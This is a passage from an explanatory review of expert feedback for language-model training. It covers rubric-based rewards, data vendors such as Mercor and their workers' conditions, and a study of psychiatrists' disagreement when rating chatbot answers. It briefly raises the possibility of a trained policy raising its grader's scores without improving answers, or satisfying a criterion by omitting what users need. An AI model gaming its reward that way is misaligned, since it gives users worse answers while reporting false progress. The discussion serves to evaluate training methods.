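where zᵢ is how strongly criterion i favours A, αᵢ is how relevant the criterion is to the prompt, and wᵢ is its general importance. The main training loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the Bradley–Terry loss with F as the difference between the two scores. After each round of training, the method looks for pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right and adds criteria that separate them.

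The weights matter more than any other part of the method. Weighting the selected criteria equally reduced accuracy from 82.8% to 64.3%. The method doesn't need people to write rubrics, but it still relies heavily on human judgement because it learned the weights from 36,591 of HelpSteer3's human comparisons.

HelpSteer3 is also a source for RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of text with the benchmark, but the method could still have learned preferences specific to HelpSteer3's annotators, who were told, for example, to choose the shorter answer when two seemed tied. On the three general benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2%, barely above the 87.0% without a rubric, and it did worse on safety. The researchers' baselines don't include an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. Including one would show how much of the gain comes from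 using rubrics.

The two kinds of rubric also differ in which pairs they get right, despite their similar scores. They disagree on 26.8% of the pairs, and each is right in about half of those. In one pair, a user wanted a personal statement polished. The human rubric required the answer to include a revised text, while the automatic one favoured an answer that gave neatly organised advice but no revision.

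*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) distinguishes a rubric's ability to tell answers apart from its match with experts' criteria, and notes that preference benchmarks measure only the first. The difference could matter in training. If good answers in the data tend to avoid unrequested extras, a criterion against extras will predict people's choices well, but a policy could satisfy it by leaving out something the user needed. Sun and colleagues did not train a policy with their rubrics, so it isn't known whether this would happen.

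### Stretching a small amount of expert work

A developer can collect a small amount of expert work and reuse it, rather than asking experts about every prompt or not asking them at all. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds human rubrics for similar questions and gives them to a model as examples. The model's rubrics are then closer to human-written ones than those written without examples, which miss much of the clinical detail. In *RUBAS* (2026), people revised the criteria for 200 training examples on the safety of AI agents. The revised version was generally stricter than the model-written ones, apparently because the models' drafts were too permissive or too vague.

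*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in fixing the expert budget in advance. The researchers work at the investment company Vanguard, where users often word their questions differently from the documents that answer them. They train a small model to rewrite each question as a better search query.

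Experts first grade about 100 rewritten questions, giving each a 0, 1 or 2 for how well the documents it finds answer the original question. They also explain each grade. The researchers turn the explanations into a rubric with four criteria: keeping the user's meaning (35% of the weight), keeping names and other key details (25%), being specific (25%) and being well formed (15%). Before training, they check the rubric against expert grades that they had set aside. A language model then applies it to every new rewrite, scoring each criterion from 0 to 2. The reward is

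R = a · R_retrieval + (1 − a) · R_expert

R_retrieval is an automatic score for how highly the search ranks passages containing the answer, reduced if the rewrite is badly formed or drops important words. R_expert is the weighted rubric score, scaled to between 0 and 1. For example, a rewrite that gets full marks except for a 1 on key details has a rubric score of 0.875. If its retrieval score is 0.6 and a is 0.7, its reward is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.875 ≈ 0.68.

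A graded reward helps because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If each of eight rewrites has a 10% chance of success and the reward is pass or fail, all eight will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the model will then learn nothing from that prompt. The table shows how often the rewards differed and how often one of the top three search results contained the answer.

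| Reward | Prompts where rewards differed | Answer in top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No training, original question | not applicable | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded retrieval score and expert rubric | 43.9% to 44.6% | 73.6% to 74.0% |

The graded retrieval score supplied nearly all the extra differences, but it only brought the model back to the level of the original questions. Adding the rubric raised it about 2 points above that level. Two language models not used in training also scored the final answers slightly higher, which makes it less likely that the policy had only learned to raise its grader's scores without improving the answers.

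This saves a great deal of expert time. One pass through 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each required about 632,000 grades, or more than 6,000 for every rewrite an expert had graded. So few expert grades are enough because the same four criteria suit every query. A rubric for medical advice would need different criteria for a missed dose of warfarin than for chest pain, so 100 graded examples would cover much less of the field.

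The experiment is also a weak test of expertise. It used Natural Questions, a set of general questions with known answers, rather than financial documents, so the answers could have been checked automatically. The four criteria are fairly obvious, and a language model might have proposed the same ones. Bansal and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with a rubric written by a language model, so the 2 points could come from using a sensible rubric, whoever wrote it.

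The validation step most distinguishes this design from the fully automatic ones, since it lets experts reject a bad rubric before it affects training. But 100 examples don't leave many for the check. If the researchers set aside 30 and the rubric agreed with the experts on 80% of them, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points. A check that size would catch a badly wrong rubric but could easily miss one that fails on rare, serious cases. Bansal and colleagues also advise repeating the check whenever the subject, the documents or the experts change, so the expert budget stays fixed only while all three stay the same.

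## How expert work is bought, with Mercor as the case

Bansal and colleagues needed experts to grade only about 100 examples, a job a large company can often give its own staff. A developer that wants chemists one month and tax lawyers the next usually goes to a vendor, which recruits and manages annotators and delivers their work as data. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that AI developers would spend over $10 billion on training data in 2025, most of it by about five companies. Developers evidently expect this data to improve their models, but they can't know in advance whether a particular purchase will.

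### A six-week contract

In his textbook, Lambert describes buying preference comparisons. Vendors have trouble finding enough good annotators, so they favour customers with large budgets or influential names, and a new team may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and others have advertised customers they never worked for. Their standard terms often forbid buyers from openly releasing anything made with the data, which may help explain why so little human preference data is public.

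Once the contract is settled, the buyer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions, including what to do in unusual cases. The buyer has to reserve mathematics or coding annotators weeks ahead. If the buyer's model isn't ready when the annotators are due to start, the buyer can't always postpone, because the vendor has already planned their next assignments.

Lambert's example is a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration. The buyer tries out each batch, tells the vendor what to change, and expects to discard more of the data for poor quality than it will later. Later batches are bigger, and by the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model.

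Discarding much of the early data may cost less than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the six batches contain 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30% of the data, and that the buyer rejects 60%, 50% and 30% of the first three and 10% of each of the others. The buyer keeps 83.5% of what it paid for, so each usable comparison costs about 20% more than the contract price per comparison. The larger risk is that calibration fails and the faults continue into the last two batches, which contain most of the data.

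This can easily happen to a team without a working training pipeline, because the team can't test a batch quickly enough to tell the vendor what is wrong. The contract continues anyway, and annotators keep comparing answers from a model the team has little confidence in. Lambert thinks even experienced buyers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never contributes to a final model.

### Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI

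Brendan Foody and two school friends founded Mercor in 2023 as an automated recruitment agency for software engineers. In early 2024, Scale AI asked it for 1,200 engineers to produce training data for coding. When the engineers complained about missing pay, Foody decided to sell to AI developers directly.

Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, twice its valuation a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports that Foody claims the company had $250 million in gross sales in the latest month and has more than 100 customers. The table adds earlier figures from SiliconANGLE (2025) and the Turkish news site Bianet.

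| Date | Gross annualised revenue | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $100 million | | SiliconANGLE |
| September 2025 | over $450 million | | SiliconANGLE |
| October 2025 | | about $10 billion | CNA |
| February 2026 | $760 million | | Bianet |
| June 2026 | about $2 billion | | Bianet |
| November 2026 | $3 billion | $20 billion | NDTV, CNA |

Gross revenue includes what Mercor pays its contractors. In August 2026, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 a day per contractor and, at that rate, roughly $1.5 billion a year in total. If Mercor's annualised revenue in August was between the figures for June and November, contractors received between half and three quarters of it.

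In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts. The 30,000 contractors would be 0.6% of that network, so the larger number is a better measure of how many people Mercor could contact than of how many are producing data.

Scale AI started by using large crowds to label images for self-driving cars and later supplied many of the human ratings for chatbots. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company, at a valuation of about $29 billion, and hired its chief executive. Meta's rivals left because they no longer considered Scale neutral, although in September its interim chief executive said it was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Surge AI, which Forbes values at about $24 billion, grew without outside investors. Dzieza and Field describe Surge's recruiting as more targeted than Scale's and its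 quality controls as tighter, and put its pay at around $30 an hour. Scale, Surge and Mercor all now advertise highly qualified people, but these comparisons don't measure whose data trains a better model.

Developers disclose little about their paid contractors. OpenAI and NVIDIA named the vendors they used for InstructGPT and HelpSteer3, but DeepSeek doesn't give the qualifications of the annotators for its rubric training. In 2026, some public statements about Mercor by the largest developers were responses to a security breach.

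Attackers breached Mercor through a compromised version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed the breach, which may have exposed company and user data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may also have exposed clients' training methods. That would be a serious loss, since a client's instructions and rubrics show what it is trying to teach its model.

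Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other developers began reconsidering theirs, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI continued its projects while checking whether its datasets were affected, as Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach* reports. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. The concern was that someone had copied the data. Copying doesn't make data worse for training, but if leaked test questions end up in a model's training data, its scores on that test will be too high.

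Mercor's revenue rose sharply in the following months, so the breach evidently didn't drive away most of its business. Losing one large client could still hurt a vendor badly. The Australian data company Appen once earned 80% of its revenue from five technology companies, and its market value later fell by 97%. Mercor now has many more than five customers, but its growth relies on the biggest AI companies, according to *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* in The Information. A vendor in this position can't easily refuse when a large client changes its requirements halfway through a project.

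### Interviews and pay

Mercor uses an AI system to interview applicants by video. In a 2026 feature for The Verge and *New York Magazine*, Dzieza follows a writer he calls Katya, whose AI interviewer asked specific questions about her résumé. Before starting work, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. Mercor's undated job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* describes a three-minute AI interview about research and reasoning, followed by a short paid assessment.

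A three-minute conversation can show whether someone speaks plausibly about their work, but little about how well they judge a model's answers. Finding that out depends on the paid assessment and on how closely Mercor reviews their first tasks. Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet. This means many people apply, but a low acceptance rate improves the data only if the interview selects the right people.

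Pay varies widely by profession. The rates below come from Mercor's listing, Dzieza, and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (January 2026).

| Work for Mercor | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Dermatologist, on tools that support medical decisions | up to $250 |
| Poet, on structure and expression | up to $150 |
| Generalist with postgraduate study or 2 to 3 years' experience | $50 to $60 |
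| Video editor, captioning and rating clips | up to $45 |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta | $21, later $16 |

A few people in the industry earn far more, as the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) suggests. Mercor's contractors told the columnist that the pay was excellent.

### A typical task

On Katya's first project, hundreds of people each wrote a prompt that someone might give a chatbot, then the ideal answer, then a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. On some projects, annotators also write a "reasoning trace", in which they explain each step towards the ideal answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

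Clients often want only prompts that their current model fails, which workers call "stumpers". If the model correctly handles the missed dose of warfarin, a pharmacist might add that the patient has just started an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. If the model overlooks the interaction, she has a usable prompt. She then writes an answer that accounts for the interaction and adds grading criteria, such as points for advising an early blood test and a deduction for telling the patient to carry on as usual.

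Keeping only the tasks that a model fails directs experts' expensive time to what the model can't yet do. But it also selects for the experts' own mistakes, because a correct model appears to fail whenever the expert's answer is wrong. Suppose a pharmacist's answers are wrong 2% of the time, and the model's errors are independent of hers. If the model answers 60% of her prompts correctly, about 3% of its apparent failures will be her mistakes. If a better model answers 95% correctly, that share rises to 28%, although her accuracy hasn't changed. Review by a second expert therefore becomes more important as models improve.

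Stumpers also take longer to write as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to submit one, because the model found the right papers on even the most obscure theories and languages. His project ended, and when they spoke he had gone five months without such work.

According to Dzieza and Field, people often spend ten hours or more refining a single rubric, and developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At $55 an hour, the pay for 10,000 ten-hour rubrics would be $5.5 million before the vendor's fee, and at a dermatologist's rate of $250 an hour it would be $25 million. Developers therefore have a strong reason to reduce the time each task takes.

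### What workers report

Dzieza explains how a developer's changing needs affect workers. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from chemists. After they produce a batch, work stops while the developer tests the effect on its model. This pause lets the developer correct its data, but it leaves annotators without work, often with no notice. The developer may then ask for something slightly different that takes longer. That makes the vendor's cost estimate too low, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster. The developer may also cancel the project or decide that it needs only organic chemists.

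Katya's first project paused two days after she joined, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. A later project was nearly identical and allowed the same amount of time, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to make the model fail. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed described rising demands, shorter target times and falling pay. A retail expert's target time for one kind of task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. A television writer switched off the tracking software when he exceeded the target time and finished the work unpaid.

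Workers on other platforms describe similar conditions. A communications specialist told Bianet that an unnamed vendor withheld pay for tasks that exceeded the time limit, which the client had sharply cut. The workforce tripled, and her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her last two weeks. On Surge's platform, people often learn they have lost their job when they log in and find no tasks.

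Mercor's workers usually know the developer only as "the client", and their contracts forbid them to tell even colleagues if they find out who it is. Some also had trouble getting help with instructions. When Mercor moved thousands of people from the $21 video-tagging project for Meta to the same work at $16, it removed the support chat channels, and workers could not find team leads to ask. Video tagging takes little expertise, but lawyers, designers and scientists also complained of inexperienced managers and contradictory instructions.

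These accounts come from people who agreed to talk to journalists, so they may be more negative than average. But Dzieza spoke with more than 30 workers, and their accounts have a lot in common. Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg replied that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time", especially as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people expecting a full-time job. Mercor also warns in its job listing that projects may end early. Hagberg's reply addresses the cancellations, but not why people worked unpaid to meet a target.

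Courts are examining some of these practices. In April 2026 Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims including that it didn't pay workers for waiting time and wrongly treated them as independent contractors. Surge and Mercor face similar lawsuits over employment status.

### Time pressure and the quality of labels

The workers' accounts are good evidence about conditions but not about the accuracy of the labels. A professional in terrible conditions may still deliver excellent data by working unpaid to finish a task properly. Two experiments come close to testing whether time pressure affects accuracy, but neither compared different deadlines. Wen and colleagues studied how training a model affected the errors made by people who were short of time. Skywork's annotators did much better with tools and a full checking procedure, which suggests that accuracy could suffer when people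 have no time to check.

Annotators working under the same short deadline probably skip the same slow steps, such as looking up a drug interaction or reading a document to the end. They would then make similar errors, which buying more tasks wouldn't correct. If hurrying only added random errors, shorter time targets could still be a good deal for the buyer. Cutting a task from eight hours to three and a half at the same hourly rate buys 2.3 times as many tasks for the same money. By the formula for when accurate labels are worth their price, the error rate in a set of comparisons could then rise from 5% to about 20% before the buyer lost information.

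Unpaid overtime can also mislead the vendor. If annotators switch off the timer after three and a half hours and work for another two, they will appear to have met the target. A manager who trusts the recorded times may conclude that the target is realistic, or shorten it again. Annotators who record their time honestly will look slow. The television writer told Dzieza that some colleagues who reported going over the target were gone the next day.

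Not knowing the client may also affect the data. A physician would write different criteria for a chatbot used by hospital staff than for one that answers the public. Clear instructions could specify who will use the chatbot without naming the client. When the instructions are unclear, annotators have to guess, whereas OpenAI's early contractors could ask its researchers.

Vendors are well placed to measure these effects because they have changed target times during projects and have their reviewers' verdicts from before and after. But the instructions often changed at the same time, so a fairer test would randomly assign annotators different amounts of time for similar tasks and have independent experts check the results without knowing how much time was allowed.

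### Annotators who use language models

Data companies forbid annotators from using language models because clients are paying for human expertise. Mercor says its tracking software is partly meant to enforce this rule, and a spokeswoman told Mint that it had caught some contractors breaking it. Her statement doesn't establish how often this happens.

For example, the retail expert whose target fell to three and a half hours asked two chatbots how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another to check whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human. The deadline led her to break the rule and to make the violation harder for a reviewer to detect.

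How much harm this does depends on what the chatbot contributes. If it helps write a prompt to stump the client's model, the client can still check that the model fails, though the prompt may be less like what a real customer would ask. An ideal answer written by a chatbot is worth less, because the client could have generated one itself for almost nothing. The same is true of rubric criteria. The model judges in RubricBench did far better with human rubrics than with their own, so an annotator who secretly lets a model write the rubric may remove most of the value the client is paying for.

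Using a model openly can have the opposite effect. Skywork's annotators used language models to check answers but made the final decisions themselves, and CriticGPT helped reviewers find errors that others had missed. A vendor could allow such uses and ask annotators to record them, so the client would know which parts of a task came from a person. A complete ban is simpler to write into a contract, but it gives annotators who use a chatbot a reason to hide it.

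## Three psychiatrists rating the same answers

Better pay, longer deadlines and workable rules about chatbots would remove some errors from expert labels, but careful experts can still give the same answer different scores. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this in psychiatry, where a bad answer can be dangerous and no laboratory test shows which answer was best. Three certified psychiatrists scored the same 360 chatbot answers. Differences between the psychiatrists, together with chance, accounted for more of the variation in scores than differences between the answers did. The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that averaging can't resolve this. Their data clearly show the disagreement but give weaker support for both conclusions.

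### The ratings

The researchers wrote 90 prompts covering ten ways a chatbot might harm someone, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion. The prompts varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. In one, a user with a drinking problem says only that their after-work routine has become more "elaborate". In another, the user says outright that they are drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every prompt.

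Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice answers and discussing their differences. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each answer. They scored each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, using written descriptions of every level. The table shows how well they agreed and the average score each gave.

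| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | A's mean | B's mean | C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
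| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

Researchers commonly treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and all eight factors are well below that. Even correctness, which sounds like a question of fact, had an ICC of only 0.204. With all the factors pooled, the ICC was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the items the psychiatrists scored.

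The psychiatrists were closer together than these figures suggest. A typical score was only about half a point from the average of the three. But most of the answers were fairly good, and harm scores averaged about 4.3 out of 5. When most answers deserve a 4 or a 5, a half-point difference between two psychiatrists is as large as the difference between a better answer and a worse one. The same psychiatrists would probably have had a higher ICC if the researchers had included some terrible answers.

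### What the negative alpha means

The boundaries factor covers how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI system and advises professional help when the user needs it. Its alpha was −0.203. Alpha can be negative without the psychiatrists scoring in opposite directions, but Jafari and colleagues interpret this value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low.

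Suppose two psychiatrists give every answer a 4 and the third gives every answer a 2. Nobody ranks the answers in the opposite order from anyone else, because nobody ranks them at all. On each answer, two of the three possible pairs of psychiatrists disagree. If we instead drew two scores at random from the whole pool, they would differ with probability 2 × (2/3) × (1/3) = 4/9. Alpha is therefore

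α = 1 − (2/3) / (4/9) = −0.5

The real scores look much like this. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. The ICC on this factor is tiny but positive, so on average the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together slightly. They therefore disagreed mostly about how high the standard should be, and much less about which answers were better.

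That distinction affects how much the disagreement matters for training, because an annotator's severity cancels out when they compare answers. Jafari and colleagues collected scores, not comparisons, so their warning about reward models goes beyond what they measured. Severity would still matter for a safety filter. A filter that blocked every answer scoring below 3 for boundaries would remove none using A's scores and about nine in ten using C's.

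### Lenient and strict raters

Psychiatrist A was the most lenient, with a mean rating of 4.19, followed by B with 3.76 and C with 3.64. A scored higher than C in 52% of cases and lower in 15%. Random error would have produced roughly equal shares, so A and C had different standards.

On the two harm factors, however, C gave the highest scores of the three, and the paper is inconsistent about what a high score means. In its results section, higher scores mean more harm, which would make C the psychiatrist who found the answers most dangerous as well as least helpful. In its methods section and the rubric in its appendix, 5 is the best score, for an answer with "no foreseeable harm", which would make C the most lenient of the three on harm.

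The appendix, where higher harm scores mean safer answers, is almost certainly right, because the psychiatrists had the rubric on screen as they worked. If higher scores meant more harm, all three would have judged typical answers from well-known models to be close to life-threatening. On the appendix's scale, C considered the answers safer than the others did but still inadequate. This doesn't show in the overall means, because C's generous harm scores offset C's strict scores on the other factors. Without the two harm factors, the gap between A and C grows from 0.55 to about 0.9 points.

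### Three clinical outlooks

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. A's first question was "could this hurt someone?", and an answer that avoided harm generally passed, even if it did little to help. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, so B failed answers that were safe but so cold that the person would close the chat. C emphasised culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot can't determine how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to, C gave high marks for boundaries only when the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

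Jafari and colleagues see these as coherent clinical philosophies that produce different scores for the same answer. This is convincing for boundaries, since C could state a rule and the scores fit it. It is weaker for the other factors, because the researchers already knew the scores when they used the interviews to look for explanations. A philosophy that can explain both very harsh and very generous scores is also a poor explanation of either, and the researchers took C's harm scores as further evidence of a demanding outlook even though those scores were lenient on the rubric's scale.

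No psychiatrist scored the same answer twice, so it is also unclear how consistent each one was. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites research in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice and, for one borderline type of finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If psychiatrists change their ratings nearly as often, some of the apparent conflict between their philosophies is ordinary inconsistency.

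The rubric probably caused part of the disagreement about boundaries. It describes a 2 as an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. An answer that recommends a doctor, doesn't overstep and never mentions being an AI fits neither description, so each psychiatrist had to decide whether the missing disclaimer mattered more than the rest of the answer. If the rubric had asked about the disclaimer and the referral separately, A and C might have given the same answers to both questions.

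The psychiatrists would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer should count. A developer can settle that for labelling with an instruction, much as OpenAI told its annotators when to put truthfulness above helpfulness. The instruction wouldn't show whether the disclaimer helps distressed people, which is a question for clinical research.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped, and they worry that long discussions would make experts conform to the group. Both points are reasonable, but 90 minutes for eight scales is only about 11 minutes per scale. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) mentions formal training for raters of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling. The training took 39 to 40 hours, and agreement on some scales was still only fair. More training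 might therefore have helped the psychiatrists without bringing them to full agreement.

### Suicide, psychosis and ADHD

The paper's table of results doesn't support its abstract's claim that the psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. They disagreed about as much over answers that might reinforce hallucinations. Scores for those answers differed from the three psychiatrists' average by a mean of 0.602 points, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. With only 36 answers in each category, the 0.004-point gap between the top two is too small to matter.

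Other evidence supports the abstract better. Seven of the ten answers with the most disagreement concerned suicide or self-harm, although only a fifth of all answers were about these topics. The gap between suicide and ADHD was also statistically significant (p = 0.022). But ten categories form 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 even if there were no real differences. Unless the researchers had planned to compare suicide with ADHD before seeing the scores, the p-value overstates the evidence.

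The psychiatrists probably disagreed more about suicide and psychosis than about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists differed in how much risk they tolerated and how directive they wanted a chatbot to be. Agreement also depended on which model wrote the answer. On boundaries, the average deviation was 0.921 points for GPT-5's answers and 0.758 for Grok-4's, so a developer can't assume that agreement measured on one model's answers will hold for another's.

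### What averaging can and cannot do

Jafari and colleagues write that neither averaging nor a larger pool of annotators can resolve the disagreement. Yet their own results show averages that are much more reliable than single scores. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters from that of one:

ICCₖ = k · ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) · ICC₁)

For the three psychiatrists, the pooled ICC of 0.269 becomes

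3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525

which is the figure the paper reports. To find the number of psychiatrists needed for a target reliability R, we can rearrange the formula:

k = R · (1 − ICC₁) / (ICC₁ · (1 − R))

For a reliability of 0.8, this gives 10.9, so a developer would need about 11 psychiatrists for each answer. For boundaries alone, it would need 42. That would be expensive but possible for a small set of important answers.

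Averaging many unreliable ratings can still produce a useful result. Kiuchi and colleagues asked 15 counselling experts to rate simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, in which one AI model played the counsellor and another the client. Single-rater ICCs for overall quality and three other scales were only 0.20 to 0.26, about as low as the psychiatrists'. But on average, the experts rated the same AI counsellor about 0.8 points higher for overall quality, on a scale of 1 to 5, when it had detailed instructions on how to structure the conversation than when it had minimal instructions.

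However, an average can be reliable without matching anybody's judgement. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give an answer a 4 for boundaries, as A might, and half would give it a 2, as C might. A panel of 100 would average about 3, with a standard error of 0.1. But the rubric defines a 3 as an answer that has a partial disclaimer but is still mildly over-directive, and none of the psychiatrists would describe the answer that way. A larger panel would make the average more stable, but the average would still be about 3.

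This may do little harm in training. If the model adds a clear reminder that it is an AI, C's score should rise, while A's shouldn't fall much, because A doesn't require the reminder but has no stated objection to it. The average then rewards an answer that both would accept. Cases where pleasing one psychiatrist displeases another are harder. Suppose one wants a chatbot to send a suicidal user straight to emergency services, and another wants it to keep the person talking. An answer that does only what the first psychiatrist wants might score 5 and 1, while a vague compromise scores 3 and 3. Both average 3, so they get the same reward, even though one experienced clinician would strongly defend the first answer and neither would strongly defend the second.

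### A panel of three

Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties, approaches and patients. Psychiatrist A had four years of clinical experience and treated children and adolescents, B had 13 years and treated adults, and C had eight years and treated both. Because they differed in several ways, the study can't show which differences affected the scores. Choosing such different raters probably also lowered agreement, though three colleagues from one clinic might have overlooked more of the same problems.

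The narrow confidence interval reported for the pooled ICC, 0.245 to 0.293, appears to cover only the uncertainty from using these particular answers, not the uncertainty from using these three psychiatrists. On boundaries, A and B had similar averages and C was far below both, so replacing C could have changed the result a great deal. The estimate of 11 psychiatrists has the same weakness, because the formula assumes that any new ones would vary about as much as these three did. Jafari and colleagues reasonably call their study an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

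### Comparing other experts fairly

Published agreement figures for other experts are often much higher than the psychiatrists', but some of them describe the average rating of a whole panel. In Kiuchi and colleagues' study, the ICC is 0.20 to 0.26 for a single rater and 0.79 to 0.84 for the panel average. The panel figures are somewhat too high, because they assume that all 15 experts rated every session. Only eight to ten experts rated each one, and with nine raters the ICC would be 0.69 to 0.76.

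In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) had five senior specialists score diagnoses and treatment plans for 60 real outpatient cases, some written by physicians and others by AI models. The reported ICCs of 0.748 to 0.940 are for the average of all five specialists, which makes traditional Chinese medicine look like more of an exception than it is. The Spearman–Brown formula gives single-rater ICCs of 0.37 to 0.76.

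Some of the remaining agreement comes from how bad a few of the models were. BianCang, a model specialised in Chinese medicine, gave 42 of the 60 patients the same diagnosis. Any specialist could tell such reports from good ones, and a wide range of quality raises the ICC. On the physicians' reports alone, the single-rater ICCs ranged from 0.26 to 0.64. The ICC for the physicians' prescriptions was 0.29, about the same as the psychiatrists' 0.295 for active listening.

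The analysis of HealthBench covers far more people and answers, with 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had only two graders. They marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, so two verdicts picked at random would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time. That implies a kappa of roughly 0.36, which is low but higher than the psychiatrists' kappa on any factor.

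### What goes with agreement

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing them gives only weak evidence about why experts agree. Comparing the same experts on two tasks is more informative. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten German physicians judge whether short answers to exam-style questions were correct. The physicians could see a reference answer but had no joint calibration, and their mean kappa was 0.61. When they rated the difficulty of each question, their alpha was only 0.21. Their expertise and working conditions were the same for both tasks, but they had no reference answer for difficulty.

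The physicians could also abstain when they lacked the knowledge to judge, and the agreement figures exclude those cases. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The kappa of 0.61 may therefore slightly overstate agreement, though letting an expert skip an answer is better than recording a guess.

Agreement also tends to be higher when experts judge something they can see in the text. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Their median kappa was 0.77 for how much practical advice the supporter gave and 0.76 for whether the supporter tried to explore the person's feelings, but only 0.29 for whether the response communicated an understanding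 of those feelings. These kappas give more weight to larger disagreements, so they are similar to single-rater ICCs. The experts were also more consistent than crowd workers, so training evidently helped people apply the same standards.

Experts need to be able to see something in the text and also agree on whether it should be there. The psychiatrists agreed least on the boundaries factor, even though whether an answer mentions being an AI is as easy to see as whether it gives advice.

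Reliability is sometimes low because raters have too little to judge. The counselling experts' single-rater ICC was only 0.03 for how well the AI counsellor responded to clients who argued against changing. The simulated clients hardly ever did this, so the experts had almost no examples to rate.

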